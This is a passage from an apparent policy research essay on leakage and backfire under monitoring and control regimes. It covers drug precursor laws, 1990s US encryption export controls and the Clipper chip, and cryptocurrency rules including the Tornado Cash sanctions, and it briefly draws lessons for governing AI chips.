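The heroin result is surprising because most of America's heroin came from Mexico and Southeast Asia. The original researchers inferred that the law, which required a few American companies to keep records, had disrupted production there. That would mean foreign producers depended on chemicals from American wholesalers.

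The 1995 closure is the clearest case of a large effect that wore off. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that methamphetamine purity fell from 90% to 20% and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months. Property and violent crime never fell substantially. In a passage reproduced in Adam Shostack's blog post *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the initial success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". That concentration did not stop producers from finding other suppliers, and leakage rose from a low level in the first months to close to 100% a year and a half later.

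The 2006 rule that controlled sodium permanganate had a longer effect. Sodium permanganate is a direct substitute for potassium permanganate, which the 1989 law had covered. American production and exports of the substitute surged in the early 2000s, which looks like displacement. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that cocaine makers had few alternatives after the 2006 rule, because there are fewer workable substitutes for the chemicals used to make cocaine than for those used to make methamphetamine, and cocaine production is harder to move.

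The result is so large that there is reason to doubt it, although this explanation is attractive. Every country that uses cocaine gets it from South America, so a real shortage should have shown up in other countries too, and Giommoni and colleagues call for someone to check. Midgette and Reuter (2024) suggest instead that American cocaine use declined because falling methamphetamine prices drew users away. They note that Andean cocaine production has grown substantially over the past decade, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting shortage of chemicals. However, weaker demand would not explain why the price doubled.

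Many of the striking results come from one team, led by James K. Cunningham. Giommoni reviewed twelve of the team's studies and considers the work among the most substantial in the field, but complains that the team sometimes assumed a rule took effect sooner than was plausible, that similar rules had very different results, and that the studies neglected other explanations for sudden changes in the market.

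A temporary shortage can still be worthwhile, because it prevents some hospital admissions altogether instead of only delaying them. But the burden of the controls may outlast the benefits. In *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, Blemings and Cunningham (a different Cunningham) (2024) conclude that the American controls were probably cost-effective at first and became less so as illegal producers adjusted, while the rules continued to inconvenience lawful buyers of cold medicine indefinitely.

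### The cold-medicine laws: fewer laboratories, the same drug supply

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted the sale of cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Each earlier federal law had exempted some products, and methamphetamine producers had switched to those. Because the states acted at different dates, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that already had a law with states that didn't yet. This "difference-in-differences" method removes the effects of changes that happened nationwide at the same time and of fixed differences between states.

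They found that the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. Production capacity fell less, by about 26%, because the reduction was largest among smaller laboratories. Estimates of the change in the price of a gram, which averaged $49, ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, and none was distinguishable from zero. Purity, if anything, rose slightly. Workplace drug tests, hospital tests and drug arrests showed no change.

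A null result is only persuasive if the study could have detected an effect. Dobkin and colleagues cite Drug Enforcement Administration figures indicating that imports from Mexico probably made up 53% of the American supply in 2004. That leaves at most 47% for domestic laboratories, so cutting their capacity by 26% would have removed about 12% of the total. Drug tests would be unlikely to detect a drop of that size, because a user who takes somewhat less still tests positive for days. But the shortage should have raised the price, and the price barely moved. Dobkin and colleagues conclude that users obtained methamphetamine from outside their own state.

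The logbooks may also have made laboratories easier to find after the law than before, because some police departments visited people whose names kept appearing in them. Dobkin and colleagues give the example of a law that halves the number of laboratories and makes each one 10% more likely to be found. Police would then report a fall of 45% instead of 50%, so the data would understate the law's effect. The same problem arises in evaluating any measure that improves surveillance.

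### Estimating leakage

Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, set out to measure how far imports replaced the lost production. They too began with a difference-in-differences comparison, which showed that the laws reduced laboratory seizures most in the middle of the United States. They took this as a sign of substitution towards Mexican methamphetamine, because regions differ in how easily they can switch to imports. A likely reason is that areas close to the border already relied on imports and had less local production to lose, while in the areas furthest away imports cost more and local producers could stay in business.

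That comparison shows that substitution happened but not how much it mattered, so Freylejer and Orr built a model of illegal production and fitted it to data on laboratory seizures and methamphetamine prices. In the model, the controls raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%, but the switch to Mexican supply made their effect on prices 62% to 83% smaller than if buyers had been unable to switch. Giommoni and colleagues report that import shares rose from around 60% to between 75% and 85% in the areas nearest the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas furthest from it.

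Suppose methamphetamine costs $50 a gram and the controls would raise the price to $125 if there were no imports. If leakage is 75%, meaning that imports cancel 75% of that $75 increase, the price rises by only $18.75, to $68.75.

These figures are high compared with the 27% average in the carbon models, but they do not amount to backfire. Freylejer and Orr compare two scenarios with the controls, one with imports and one without. To test for backfire, they would have to compare scenarios with and without the controls, and measure harm instead of price. In their model, the controls still raised the price of methamphetamine, which on its own should reduce use. The model does not measure whether a gram from Mexico did more harm than a gram from an American laboratory.

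The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the previous one. Giommoni and colleagues report that the Freylejer and Orr study estimated price rises of 30% to 35% near the border and 40% to 55% furthest from it. Dobkin and colleagues found changes of between −4% and +6% in recorded prices over much the same period. Method may explain part of the gap. If the laws increased demand for Mexican methamphetamine and so raised its price everywhere, a comparison between states would miss the increase, because prices would also have risen in states without a law. But the model, unlike the recorded prices, depends on assumptions about how producers behave. It seems safest to put leakage from the state laws between about 60% and nearly 100%.

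### Project STOP, an electronic record of sales

Most precursor laws restrict access to chemicals, but Australia's Project STOP comes closer to monitoring alone. It began in Queensland in November 2005 and is aimed at "pseudo-runners", people who go from pharmacy to pharmacy buying cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine for methamphetamine producers. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016) explains that the pharmacist enters the details of the customer's identity document and sees in real time whether that person has recently bought pseudoephedrine, or been refused it, at any other participating pharmacy. The pharmacist then decides whether to sell. Police can see the records through a secure website, which also maps the movements of suspected runners, according to the Pharmacy Guild of Australia's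 *Project STOP*.

Project STOP is an imperfect test of monitoring because pharmacists can refuse a sale, police can act on what they see, and Australia tightened its rules on selling pseudoephedrine in 2006, soon after the project began. But refusals are rare. Pharmacies in Western Australia refused 0.9% of the more than 2.5 million requests they recorded between December 2007 and February 2014.

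Western Australia made recording compulsory in November 2010. Hattingh and colleagues found no sudden drop in requests, but requests per head then fell by about 7% a year. Refusals, which had been rising by 14% a year, levelled off for six to eight months and then fell by 20% a year. Hattingh and colleagues think the system succeeded in dealing with suspicious sales. That may be right, but runners might also have gone to New South Wales, Victoria or Tasmania, where recording was still voluntary, or lost their customers to imported methamphetamine. The study had no comparison state to help distinguish these explanations.

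The results from Queensland are harder to interpret. In *Assessing the utility of Project STOP in reducing pseudoephedrine diversion*, Ferris, Devaney and colleagues (2016) concluded that the system, which 95% of the state's pharmacies were using by then, reduces diversion when pharmacists use it consistently. But the number of laboratories police found had been falling slowly, and it rose significantly once 90% of pharmacies had joined. There may have been more laboratories, or the new records may have helped police find more of them. The Pharmacy Guild credits the system with laboratory discoveries and arrests, but the Guild is not neutral, because a company it owns helped develop the software. A separate study that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed found no change in arrests for producing methamphetamine and a rise in arrests for supplying it.

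Methamphetamine remained available in Queensland regardless of what happened to the laboratories. Safety Solutions' *Qld wastewater reveals meth secrets* (2016) reports that drug residues in sewage pointed to a 4.8-fold increase in consumption in one coastal city between 2009 and 2015, and a 3.4-fold increase in an inland one. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission's *Clandestine laboratories and precursors* reports that the number of laboratories police found across Australia continued to fall, to 575 in 2015–16, while the proportion that were industrial-scale rose. The reasons Ferris and colleagues give for Project STOP having so little effect on production include imports from elsewhere and changes in production methods and police practice.

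These observations suggest that the records made it harder to get precursors from pharmacies, and that larger suppliers more than replaced the lost supply. They do not show that the records caused those suppliers to grow. Consumption might have risen just as fast in Queensland without Project STOP, and the sewage studies covered only two places, both of which had it.

### Mexico's controls and the change of route

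Mexico began to limit pseudoephedrine imports in 2005, added a central register of customers and sales in 2006, and required prescriptions in 2007 before banning the chemical in 2008. In March 2007 it also shut down a pharmaceutical company that it accused of importing pseudoephedrine illegally. That closure had the largest effect. Giommoni and colleagues report that methamphetamine treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. The register and the prescription rule had no detectable effect. The ban reduced treatment admissions in Mexico by 15% but had no measurable effect in the United States, perhaps because producers had already begun to change their methods.

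Producers switched to a method that starts from the chemical P-2-P instead of pseudoephedrine. This is displacement from one technique to another, which doesn't require anyone to move. At first it may have left users with a weaker product. After Mexico's first controls, a measure of how often American drug seizures contained the more potent form of methamphetamine fell by 62%. If producers could have switched without losing quality, there would have been no reason for the fall.

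Governments responded by placing some of the P-2-P chemicals under international control, and some producers switched chemicals again. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's World Drug Report 2026, describes growing reliance on P-2-P chemicals between 2014 and 2021. After 2022, traffickers in some countries seem to have gone back mainly to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two thirds of the methamphetamine precursors authorities seized in 2024.

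The return to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine is partial. They are the most common precursors in Africa and in East and Southeast Asia, but P-2-P chemicals still dominate in Mexico and Europe. The global mix could therefore have changed because authorities seized more in Asia, even if no producer changed route. Sources also disagree about Asia. *The Mekong methamphetamine economy*, published by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes producers in the Mekong region moving away from these two chemicals towards a wide range of others. It also warns that seizures are an unreliable guide to production.

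That warning applies to most of the recent data. UNODC reports that worldwide seizures of methamphetamine tripled between 2014 and 2024, while the quantity of precursors authorities intercepted fell by 85% and the number of laboratories they dismantled fell by 94%. It attributes the declines to larger-scale production, relocation to countries with weaker controls, and a narrower definition of a laboratory, which no longer includes storage and dumping sites. The first two would mean that authorities were detecting less of a growing industry. The third only changes what is counted, and UNODC does not say how much of the decline it explains.

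The National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) found that precursor controls, including Mexico's current monitoring system, SISUS, coincided with declines in observed shipments. It cautions that mislabelling, new routes and corruption can hide the trade. The declines could therefore mean that monitoring is deterring traffickers or that they have learned to avoid it.

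### Whether the new supply was worse than the old

The supply that replaced the American laboratories was probably worse for users. Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market* describes the mass-produced Mexican drug as purer and cheaper. Midgette and Reuter write that methamphetamine in the United States is now cheaper and more potent than it was in the early 1990s. A purer drug at a lower price means more use and more dangerous doses.

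After Canada's 2003 precursor controls, the purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by about 15 percentage points. Giommoni and colleagues say the policy backfired because Mexican producers replaced the lost supply. But purity fell by almost as much after the next phase of the controls, so the evidence for a lasting change is weak. Crime rose slightly after the American state laws, with burglaries up 3.2%. Users may have stolen more to pay for a more expensive drug, but Dobkin and colleagues did not find that its price had risen.

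However, home laboratories catch fire, poison the people around them and leave toxic waste behind. Dobkin and colleagues count closing the laboratories as a policy success in itself, even if consumption stays the same. None of these studies has attempted a full comparison, which would weigh fewer fires and poisonings in American homes against more harm from a purer drug and more money for Mexican criminal groups.

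It is also doubtful that the controls caused the change. Imports already supplied over half of the American market in 2004, when the first state laws were just coming in, and the number of laboratories began to fall before most of the laws took effect. As early as 1996, researchers saw a 40% rise in methamphetamine smoking in California, which they linked to the spread of Mexican methamphetamine. Mexican producers were getting better at large-scale production throughout this period and could probably have undercut small American laboratories even without the pharmacy rules. The controls may have sped up the change by removing these competitors and sending their customers to Mexican producers. Researchers would need a similar market without controls to measure how much the controls sped it up, and they have not found one.

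The same question arises with fentanyl, where the stakes are much higher. Brookings' *China, Mexico, and America's fight against the fentanyl epidemic* reports that since China placed all fentanyl-type drugs under control in May 2019, it has become the principal source of the precursors that Mexican groups use to make fentanyl. Many of those chemicals have lawful uses and are not on any control list. Synthetic opioids killed 74,702 people in the United States in 2023, yet Giommoni and colleagues found no study of fentanyl precursor controls that met their standards.

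## Encryption controls: when buyers refuse a product built to be monitored

American encryption policy in the 1990s changed the product itself, whereas precursor laws restrict an ingredient and most people who take the finished drug never hear of them. For most of that decade, US companies could generally sell foreigners only weak encryption. In 1993 the government began to promote a strong encryption chip whose keys the police could obtain. Buyers knew roughly what they were getting and could look for alternatives.

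Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, so security depends partly on the key's length, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

### The 40-bit limit on exports

According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, before 1996 the State Department's munitions list included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits. Officials usually made exceptions for banks and for the foreign offices of American firms. Inside the United States, anyone could sell or use encryption of any strength.

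A 40-bit key gave little protection. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the main official study of the policy, describes how an MIT student broke one in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. That machine could try every 40-bit key in 15 days, but would need about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key. The Council's committee found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

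The committee concluded that the export rules were meant both to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government watch and influence what companies developed. A company that wanted to export a product had to explain it to officials in detail.

Some companies and customers avoided the licensing process even when the rules would have allowed a sale. One company removed every encryption feature from a product, including identity checks for users, which the rules exempted. Some foreign customers never approached American sellers because they expected a long wait for a licence. In another case, the State Department held up an export to an American bank's branch in China because of the country's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. These examples support the premise that oversight can be burdensome enough to drive people elsewhere. But the burden came mostly from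 delay and uncertainty, so a quick and predictable check might not have had the same effect.

The government relaxed the rules in stages. In late 1996 it moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer submitted a plan to build products with a way to recover the keys. New rules in January 2000 removed most of the remaining limits but kept some monitoring. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists a review of each product before sale and reports after export, as well as licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

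### The Clipper chip and key escrow

Key escrow means leaving a copy of a key with a third party, who may hand it over only under agreed conditions. The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993, applied this idea to telephone calls. Each chip had its own permanent key, and the government would split a copy of it between the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Police with a court order could obtain both parts, combine them and decode calls made with that device. Anyone else would have to break an 80-bit key, which was much stronger than the keys in most products at the time. Nobody in the private sector had to use Clipper, and manufacturers could export it freely.

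Blaze, a cryptographer who worked for AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the chip was a response to a device for encrypting ordinary telephone calls, which the company announced in 1992. Officials worried that criminals would use the device, so they persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a significant number of the new version. AT&T recalled the original model. No other company made a full product based on the system.

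AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices by early 1996, according to the National Research Council. That total covers four models, two of which had no Clipper chip, so the number with escrowed keys was lower. The model that contained only Clipper went mainly to US government customers. In early 1993, officials planned to buy 9,000 devices for about $9 million. If they did, the government bought at least 60% of all devices sold. Most of the government's devices stayed unopened in storage for over ten years, according to Blaze's note *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

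These sales figures don't show whether buyers objected to monitoring, because the device had other drawbacks. It cost over $1,000 and was useful only for calls to someone else who had one. The government expected to pay about the same price with or without Clipper, so the version without escrow might have sold badly too. Separate sales figures for AT&T's escrowed and unescrowed models would be a much better test, but the Council gives only the total.

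The public comments on the proposed standard, almost all of them hostile, are better evidence of distrust. Critics objected that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's eavesdropping agency, had designed the cipher and kept it secret, and that the government would hold the keys. Many also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. The administration said it had no such plans, but the Council pointed out that no administration can bind its successors.

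The Council expected careless criminals to use whatever device was at hand and careful ones to find a device without escrow. It thought foreign governments were "highly unlikely" to buy a product that the U.S. government had openly said it could decode. Administration officials accepted that they would miss the careful criminals and aimed to catch the careless ones. That was a reasonable goal, but it depended on most people choosing escrowed devices, which never happened.

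This gives some support to the premise that the people who switch to unmonitored products are the ones it matters most to monitor, though the Council inferred what criminals would do and did not count how many switched. For AI, the Clipper case suggests that monitoring works best when it comes with a product most buyers already want. Nvidia already has customers for its chips, an advantage Clipper lacked.

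Most people who didn't buy a Clipper device probably kept using ordinary telephones, which the police could tap with a court order. So although the scheme failed, it may have pushed very few calls onto unmonitored alternatives.

### Counting foreign encryption products

Opponents of the export rules relied heavily on "foreign availability", the idea that a control achieves little if buyers can get an equivalent product from another country. American law required the Commerce Department to consider foreign availability when licensing civilian goods that also had military uses, but let the State Department decide whether to consider it for munitions. The PROTECT Act, a 1999 Senate bill, would have allowed companies to export strong encryption whenever foreign products matched it. A Senate committee approved the bill, but it went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's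 *Encryption Export Controls*.

Researchers tried to measure foreign availability by counting products. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began a survey in 1993. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated it in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), and Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar tried to repeat the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016).

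| Date of count | Foreign products | American products | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 29, excluding the US |
| May 1999 | 805 | Not systematically updated | 35, excluding the US |
| February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 55, including the US |

The number of foreign products rose by 23% in the 17 months to May 1999. But Hoffman and colleagues updated only the foreign list, and they expected that the number of American products had grown too. The internet's rapid growth was creating demand for encryption everywhere, so the increase doesn't show that the export rules helped foreign suppliers compete. The team found products through mailing lists, trade publications and web searches, and would have found more with a longer search. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, partly funded the team, and two of the team's five members worked for an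 American security software company.

The number of foreign products is also weak evidence of their quality. Hoffman and colleagues could confirm that at least 167 of the 805 foreign products, or 21%, used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. They judged foreign and American products to be about equally good on average. The National Research Council had been more doubtful about an earlier version of the survey. It noted that Trusted Information Systems had collected brochures for more than 800 products but obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious flaws, including a British product's acceptance of a one-character key. It added that American products were not necessarily better.

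The surveys didn't measure sales either. A hobbyist's free program and a browser with millions of users each counted as one product. The Council cites figures showing that American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales. It also cites a government study that found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in.

The histories of individual companies are better evidence that the rules helped foreign suppliers. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report by government advisers on Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and within four years it had half the European market. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product that added strong encryption to web connections where the exported version of a browser allowed only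 40 bits. Few customers would have wanted it without the American rules. The advisers also reported that foreign governments and security companies were telling customers that all American encryption contained a back door.

But export controls do not explain every foreign success. Check Point of Israel led the world market for firewalls, which protect company networks, and it earned 45% of its revenue in the United States, where its American competitors could sell encryption of any strength.

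By 2016 the number of foreign products had fallen by about a third. This is consistent with the claim, since relaxing the controls should have reduced the number of foreign suppliers if the controls had been sustaining them, but there are other possible explanations. Schneier and colleagues collected most of their list by asking the readers of a security blog and newsletter, and were sure they could find dozens more products. Very few of the products in the 1999 survey still existed. Schneier and colleagues think there are fewer products mainly because the internet lets buyers get software from anywhere.

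They also argue that the 1999 survey showed that export restrictions did nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption, but the survey could not have shown this, because nobody knows how many products would have existed without the restrictions. Their claim that switching is easy is better supported. The foreign products they found included 104 for encrypting messages and 61 for private network connections, and 44% of all the foreign products were free. They judged quality from marketing material, but a careful criminal needs only one good product. For software, then, evaders have an alternative at a price they will pay.

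Schneier and colleagues still found far more products from the United States than from any other country (Germany came second, with 112), and American products were the most widely used. The 2000 rules had kept product reviews and sales reports, so this kind of monitoring evidently did not drive the industry's customers away. This was a mild test, since a sales report doesn't help anyone read a customer's messages, but sales reporting is more like a register of AI chips than Clipper was.

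### Whether delay was a success

The export rules look more successful when judged by their purpose. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected encryption to reduce their ability to eavesdrop in the long run and wanted to postpone that. The council's committee agreed that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding" the use of encryption worldwide. American software dominated the market, foreign companies had not filled the gap, and most people use encryption only when it is built into software they already have.

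The government applied the same logic to PGP, a free program for encrypting email. After someone posted it on the internet, prosecutors investigated its author, Philip Zimmermann, and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. The Council explains that officials were concerned about the number of users, because 20 million copies abroad might threaten national security even though two posed no plausible threat. Critics saw the investigation as pointless because the program was already available abroad.

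The export rules also slowed the use of encryption inside the United States, where they did not apply. Netscape offered a 40-bit version of its browser as a download and sold a much stronger version in shops. The download was easier to get, so more Americans used it. Other companies found it too expensive to maintain two versions and sold the weaker one everywhere. The FBI told the Council that export controls may well have slowed domestic sales. In *It Came From Planet Clipper*, the legal scholar Michael Froomkin thought they had probably held back encryption at home.

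The length of the delay is much less certain. Encryption became standard on many popular services only in the 2010s. WhatsApp, for example, finished introducing it for all its users' messages in 2016. Blaze suggests that the controls could have had such a long effect because the dispute preoccupied cryptographers just as engineers were laying the foundations of the web, and later users inherited the poor security of those years. But most of the restrictions had ended by 2000, and slow computers, extra costs and a lack of public interest also held encryption back. The Council could not separate the effect of the rules from that of indifference, because few Americans used encryption either. The controls probably delayed the widespread use of encryption by several years, and possibly by decades, though the longer delay is unproven.

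The delay also didn't apply to major powers, which made their own encryption. The Council called that encryption unbreakable for all practical purposes, and American export rules could not affect it. Leakage was close to 100% for those governments, but probably much lower for ordinary foreign businesses, which wanted a familiar product backed by a reputable company.

### FREAK and Logjam

In the 1990s an American web server had to communicate with domestic browsers that used strong encryption and foreign ones that used weak encryption, so programmers built both kinds into internet software. Much of that software still contained the weak "export-grade" modes after 2000, even though the rules that had made them necessary had ended and hardly anyone needed them.

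In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws caused by these leftovers, FREAK and Logjam. An attacker who could interfere with a connection might exploit the old modes even if the user and the website both had strong encryption. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable to Logjam. Browser makers changed their software in response. The 8.4% figure does not show how many people attackers harmed.

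Even so, the flaws exposed people who had never tried to avoid surveillance, 15 years after the government had given up most of the policy. Schneier and colleagues predict that under any law requiring back doors, careful criminals will likewise switch to another product while ordinary users stay and bear the risk.

A measure can backfire even if nobody moves, if it makes a product less secure for those who stay. When the harm stayers suffer is counted along with the harm they cause, e in the earlier inequality (the cut in stayers' harm) can be negative. This differs from the backfire in the four premises, which depends on people who move becoming more dangerous.

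The weak modes resulted from limits on encryption strength, not from record-keeping, so they are no argument against registers or sales reports. But they are relevant to any security mechanism that governments require in every AI chip. A flaw in a remote off switch could let an attacker disable a data centre, whereas a flaw in a location check should do less damage if the check can only answer a timing signal. Either flaw could last as long as the chips are in use.

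### Why chips differ from software

The National Research Council thought governments could control encryption hardware about as well as other munitions. Software was much harder to control, because one disk carried abroad could be copied perfectly without limit. The Clipper chip was hardware, but it had to compete with software. Blaze recalls critics asking why the industry should adopt an expensive chip just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to do the encryption themselves.

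The premise that an alternative exists is much weaker for AI chips than it was for encryption software. A free encryption program can gain a million users at almost no cost, but a rival chipmaker that wants to supply a cluster of 30,000 chips has to manufacture every one of them. Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed to train a large AI model, but no program can replace them. A long list of foreign chip designs would not strengthen the premise, because a usable alternative depends on how many chips the foreign suppliers can make, how fast the chips are and what they cost.

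The comparison with encryption fits trained models better than chips, because anyone who has a model file can copy it. Buyers may also distrust American chips as they did American encryption, since Chinese concern about tracking in the chips resembles the rumours about back doors in the encryption.

Foreign availability can also change while a policy is in force. The Council noticed that officials judged it by the products already on sale, while companies worried about what their competitors would soon be able to sell. Congress faces the same choice between current and expected supply with Representative Huizenga's proposed waiver, which depends partly on chips outside the scheme being plentiful. By the time those chips were plentiful, American companies might already have lost customers who would be slow to return.

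The Council saw a risk to security in that, as well as a commercial cost. Foreign suppliers answer to their own governments, and Washington would know less about their products and have less influence over who bought them. This is one way switching to foreign suppliers could make matters worse, as the last of the four premises requires. But the Council described it as a risk, and the later surveys did not test whether it happened.

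## Cryptocurrency: who leaves monitored services and who stays

The National Research Council had to infer which criminals would avoid Clipper, because nobody had a record of who used which device. Cryptocurrency comes closer to providing such a record, because Bitcoin, Ethereum and similar systems keep payments on a public ledger, a list that anyone can read. The ledger shows the addresses that sent and received each payment, but no names.

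Exchanges, the companies where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can connect a customer's name to an address if they check identities. Investigators can then follow that person's payments along the ledger. People who want to avoid this can choose an exchange with looser checks, deal directly with each other, or use a mixer, a service that pools many users' funds so that observers can't easily match withdrawals to deposits.

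### How monitoring sorts users

If monitoring bothers people with something to hide more than it bothers everyone else, most ordinary customers will stay, and the average person who leaves will be riskier than the average customer.

Suppose an exchange has 1,000 ordinary customers and ten who launder money. When it starts checking identities, 20 ordinary customers leave because they dislike the paperwork, and six launderers leave too. Launderers were 1% of the customers but make up 23% of those who left.

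Moving did not make the six launderers more harmful (k is zero), so the check has not backfired. But if launderers cause all the harm, d, the share of harm that moves, is 60%, even though fewer than 3% of customers have left. If the four who stay launder half as much as before, the six who left would have to become more than a third more harmful for the check to backfire.

Sorting can even help investigators, by giving them 26 departures to look into instead of 1,010 accounts, but only if they can see who left. With cryptocurrency they often can, because a public ledger shows where money has been when it returns to a licensed exchange, whereas computing has no such ledger.

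### Identity and transfer rules for exchanges

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended its rules to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and 2019. Exchanges must identify their customers and, under the "Travel Rule", send the payer's and recipient's details with a transfer.

FATF (2026) reports that 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered its question on the Travel Rule have passed a law to implement it. That share rose from 73% to 83% in a year, partly because fewer jurisdictions answered; the number with a law rose only from 85 to 91. Those 91 make up 44% of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network. Of the 91, 55 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under the law. The other 36 said they had, but FATF did not check their answers. People who want a less closely supervised exchange therefore still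 have many options.

Offshore exchanges, which serve customers in countries where they have no office, compete for this business. According to FATF, some ask for less identification, and they charge lower fees because they spend less on compliance. They advertise on social media and sponsor local events, and they appeal to people who don't know which exchanges have a licence. So some of their customers probably just want lower fees and have nothing to hide, which makes the sorting less sharp than in the example.

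Other evidence points towards sorting. Some offshore exchanges trade through accounts at licensed ones. FATF reports that these accounts made up a small share of the licensed exchange's business but handled a volume of illicit transactions well beyond an ordinary customer's. FATF gives no figures and presumably heard about the worst cases. A proper test would follow the customers of an exchange that introduced identity checks and compare them with the customers of one that didn't. FATF's survey counts laws and inspections, so it can't show which customers moved.

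Figures from blockchain analysis companies do not fill this gap well. These companies infer which addresses share an owner, label some of them as criminal, and sell the results to exchanges and police. When they get better at finding criminal addresses, their totals rise even if crime doesn't. FATF tried to measure direct transfers between users, which don't go through an exchange, but could not give definitive figures because the companies' data differed too much. Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of these transfers, 58 rated it high, yet only 31 of 133 collect data on the size of the market.

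FATF also describes a criminal business that built its own alternative. Many criminals use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows the dollar or another currency, and some issuers can freeze a user's coins when the authorities ask. One issuer froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodian financial group, which had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. The group then launched its own stablecoin and marketed it as impossible to freeze. FATF sees a direct causal link between the freeze and the launch.

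This supports the premise that the people who leave monitored services are the ones who matter. But the group was reacting to a freeze, which is a restriction. The frozen money was also less than 1% of what the group had laundered. FATF does not report how much money moved to the new coin.

### Tornado Cash after the US sanctions

Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as a program on Ethereum, and nobody, including its creators, can alter it or switch it off. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), and later withdraws it to a new address. A cryptographic proof submitted with the withdrawal shows that the user made one of the deposits without revealing which. With 1,000 depositors, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing the right one, so more depositors give each user more privacy.

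On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, prohibiting Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury alleged that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. According to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*, at least $455 million of this was stolen for North Korea, though the mixer also had legitimate users. The sanctions restricted an unmonitored alternative, so the case can show whether a government can make such an alternative less useful and who keeps using it, but not how people respond to monitoring.

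Three studies used blockchain records to measure the fall in use of Tornado Cash after the sanctions. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers Ethereum. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) covers Ethereum and two other blockchains on which Tornado Cash runs. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) covers the first weeks after the sanctions.

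| Study | Measure | Period after the sanctions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | Daily deposits | To 1 October 2022 | 83% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly transactions | To December 2023 | 72% |
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions | First month | Over 90% |

The 90% figure is doubtful for Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues put the average before the sanctions at more than 3,800 deposits a week, which would add up to over half a million by August 2022, but their table lists about 202,000 for the whole period to June 2025. A fall of around three quarters seems a safer estimate.

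The studies also disagree about the money left in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that after a rush of withdrawals, the 0.1, 1 and 10 ETH pools grew larger than their pre-sanctions averages. Only the 100 ETH pool, which holds most of the money, stayed below its average. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools held over 200,000 ETH, lost more than two thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. But in their table, total deposits exceed total withdrawals by about 148,000 ETH as of June 2025, which fits a partial recovery better than a continuing decline.

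The program kept working throughout, but it became harder to use because its main websites went offline and some exchanges blocked payments connected with it. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* also tracked one rival mixer. Few users seem to have moved there, since its activity rose only slightly from almost nothing. Others may have gone to services outside the study.

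None of the three studies separated criminal users from lawful ones, so it is hard to tell whether criminals were more likely than others to stay. In the first eight weeks, 487 addresses deposited about $63 million, or roughly $129,000 each, and only 75 had deposited before. The rest may have belonged to wealthy newcomers who ignored the sanctions, or to existing users, since one person can open many addresses and people who use mixers have good reason to. Over the longer period that Brownworth and colleagues studied, new depositing addresses fell by 76%, almost exactly as much as deposits, so the mix of old and new addresses hardly changed.

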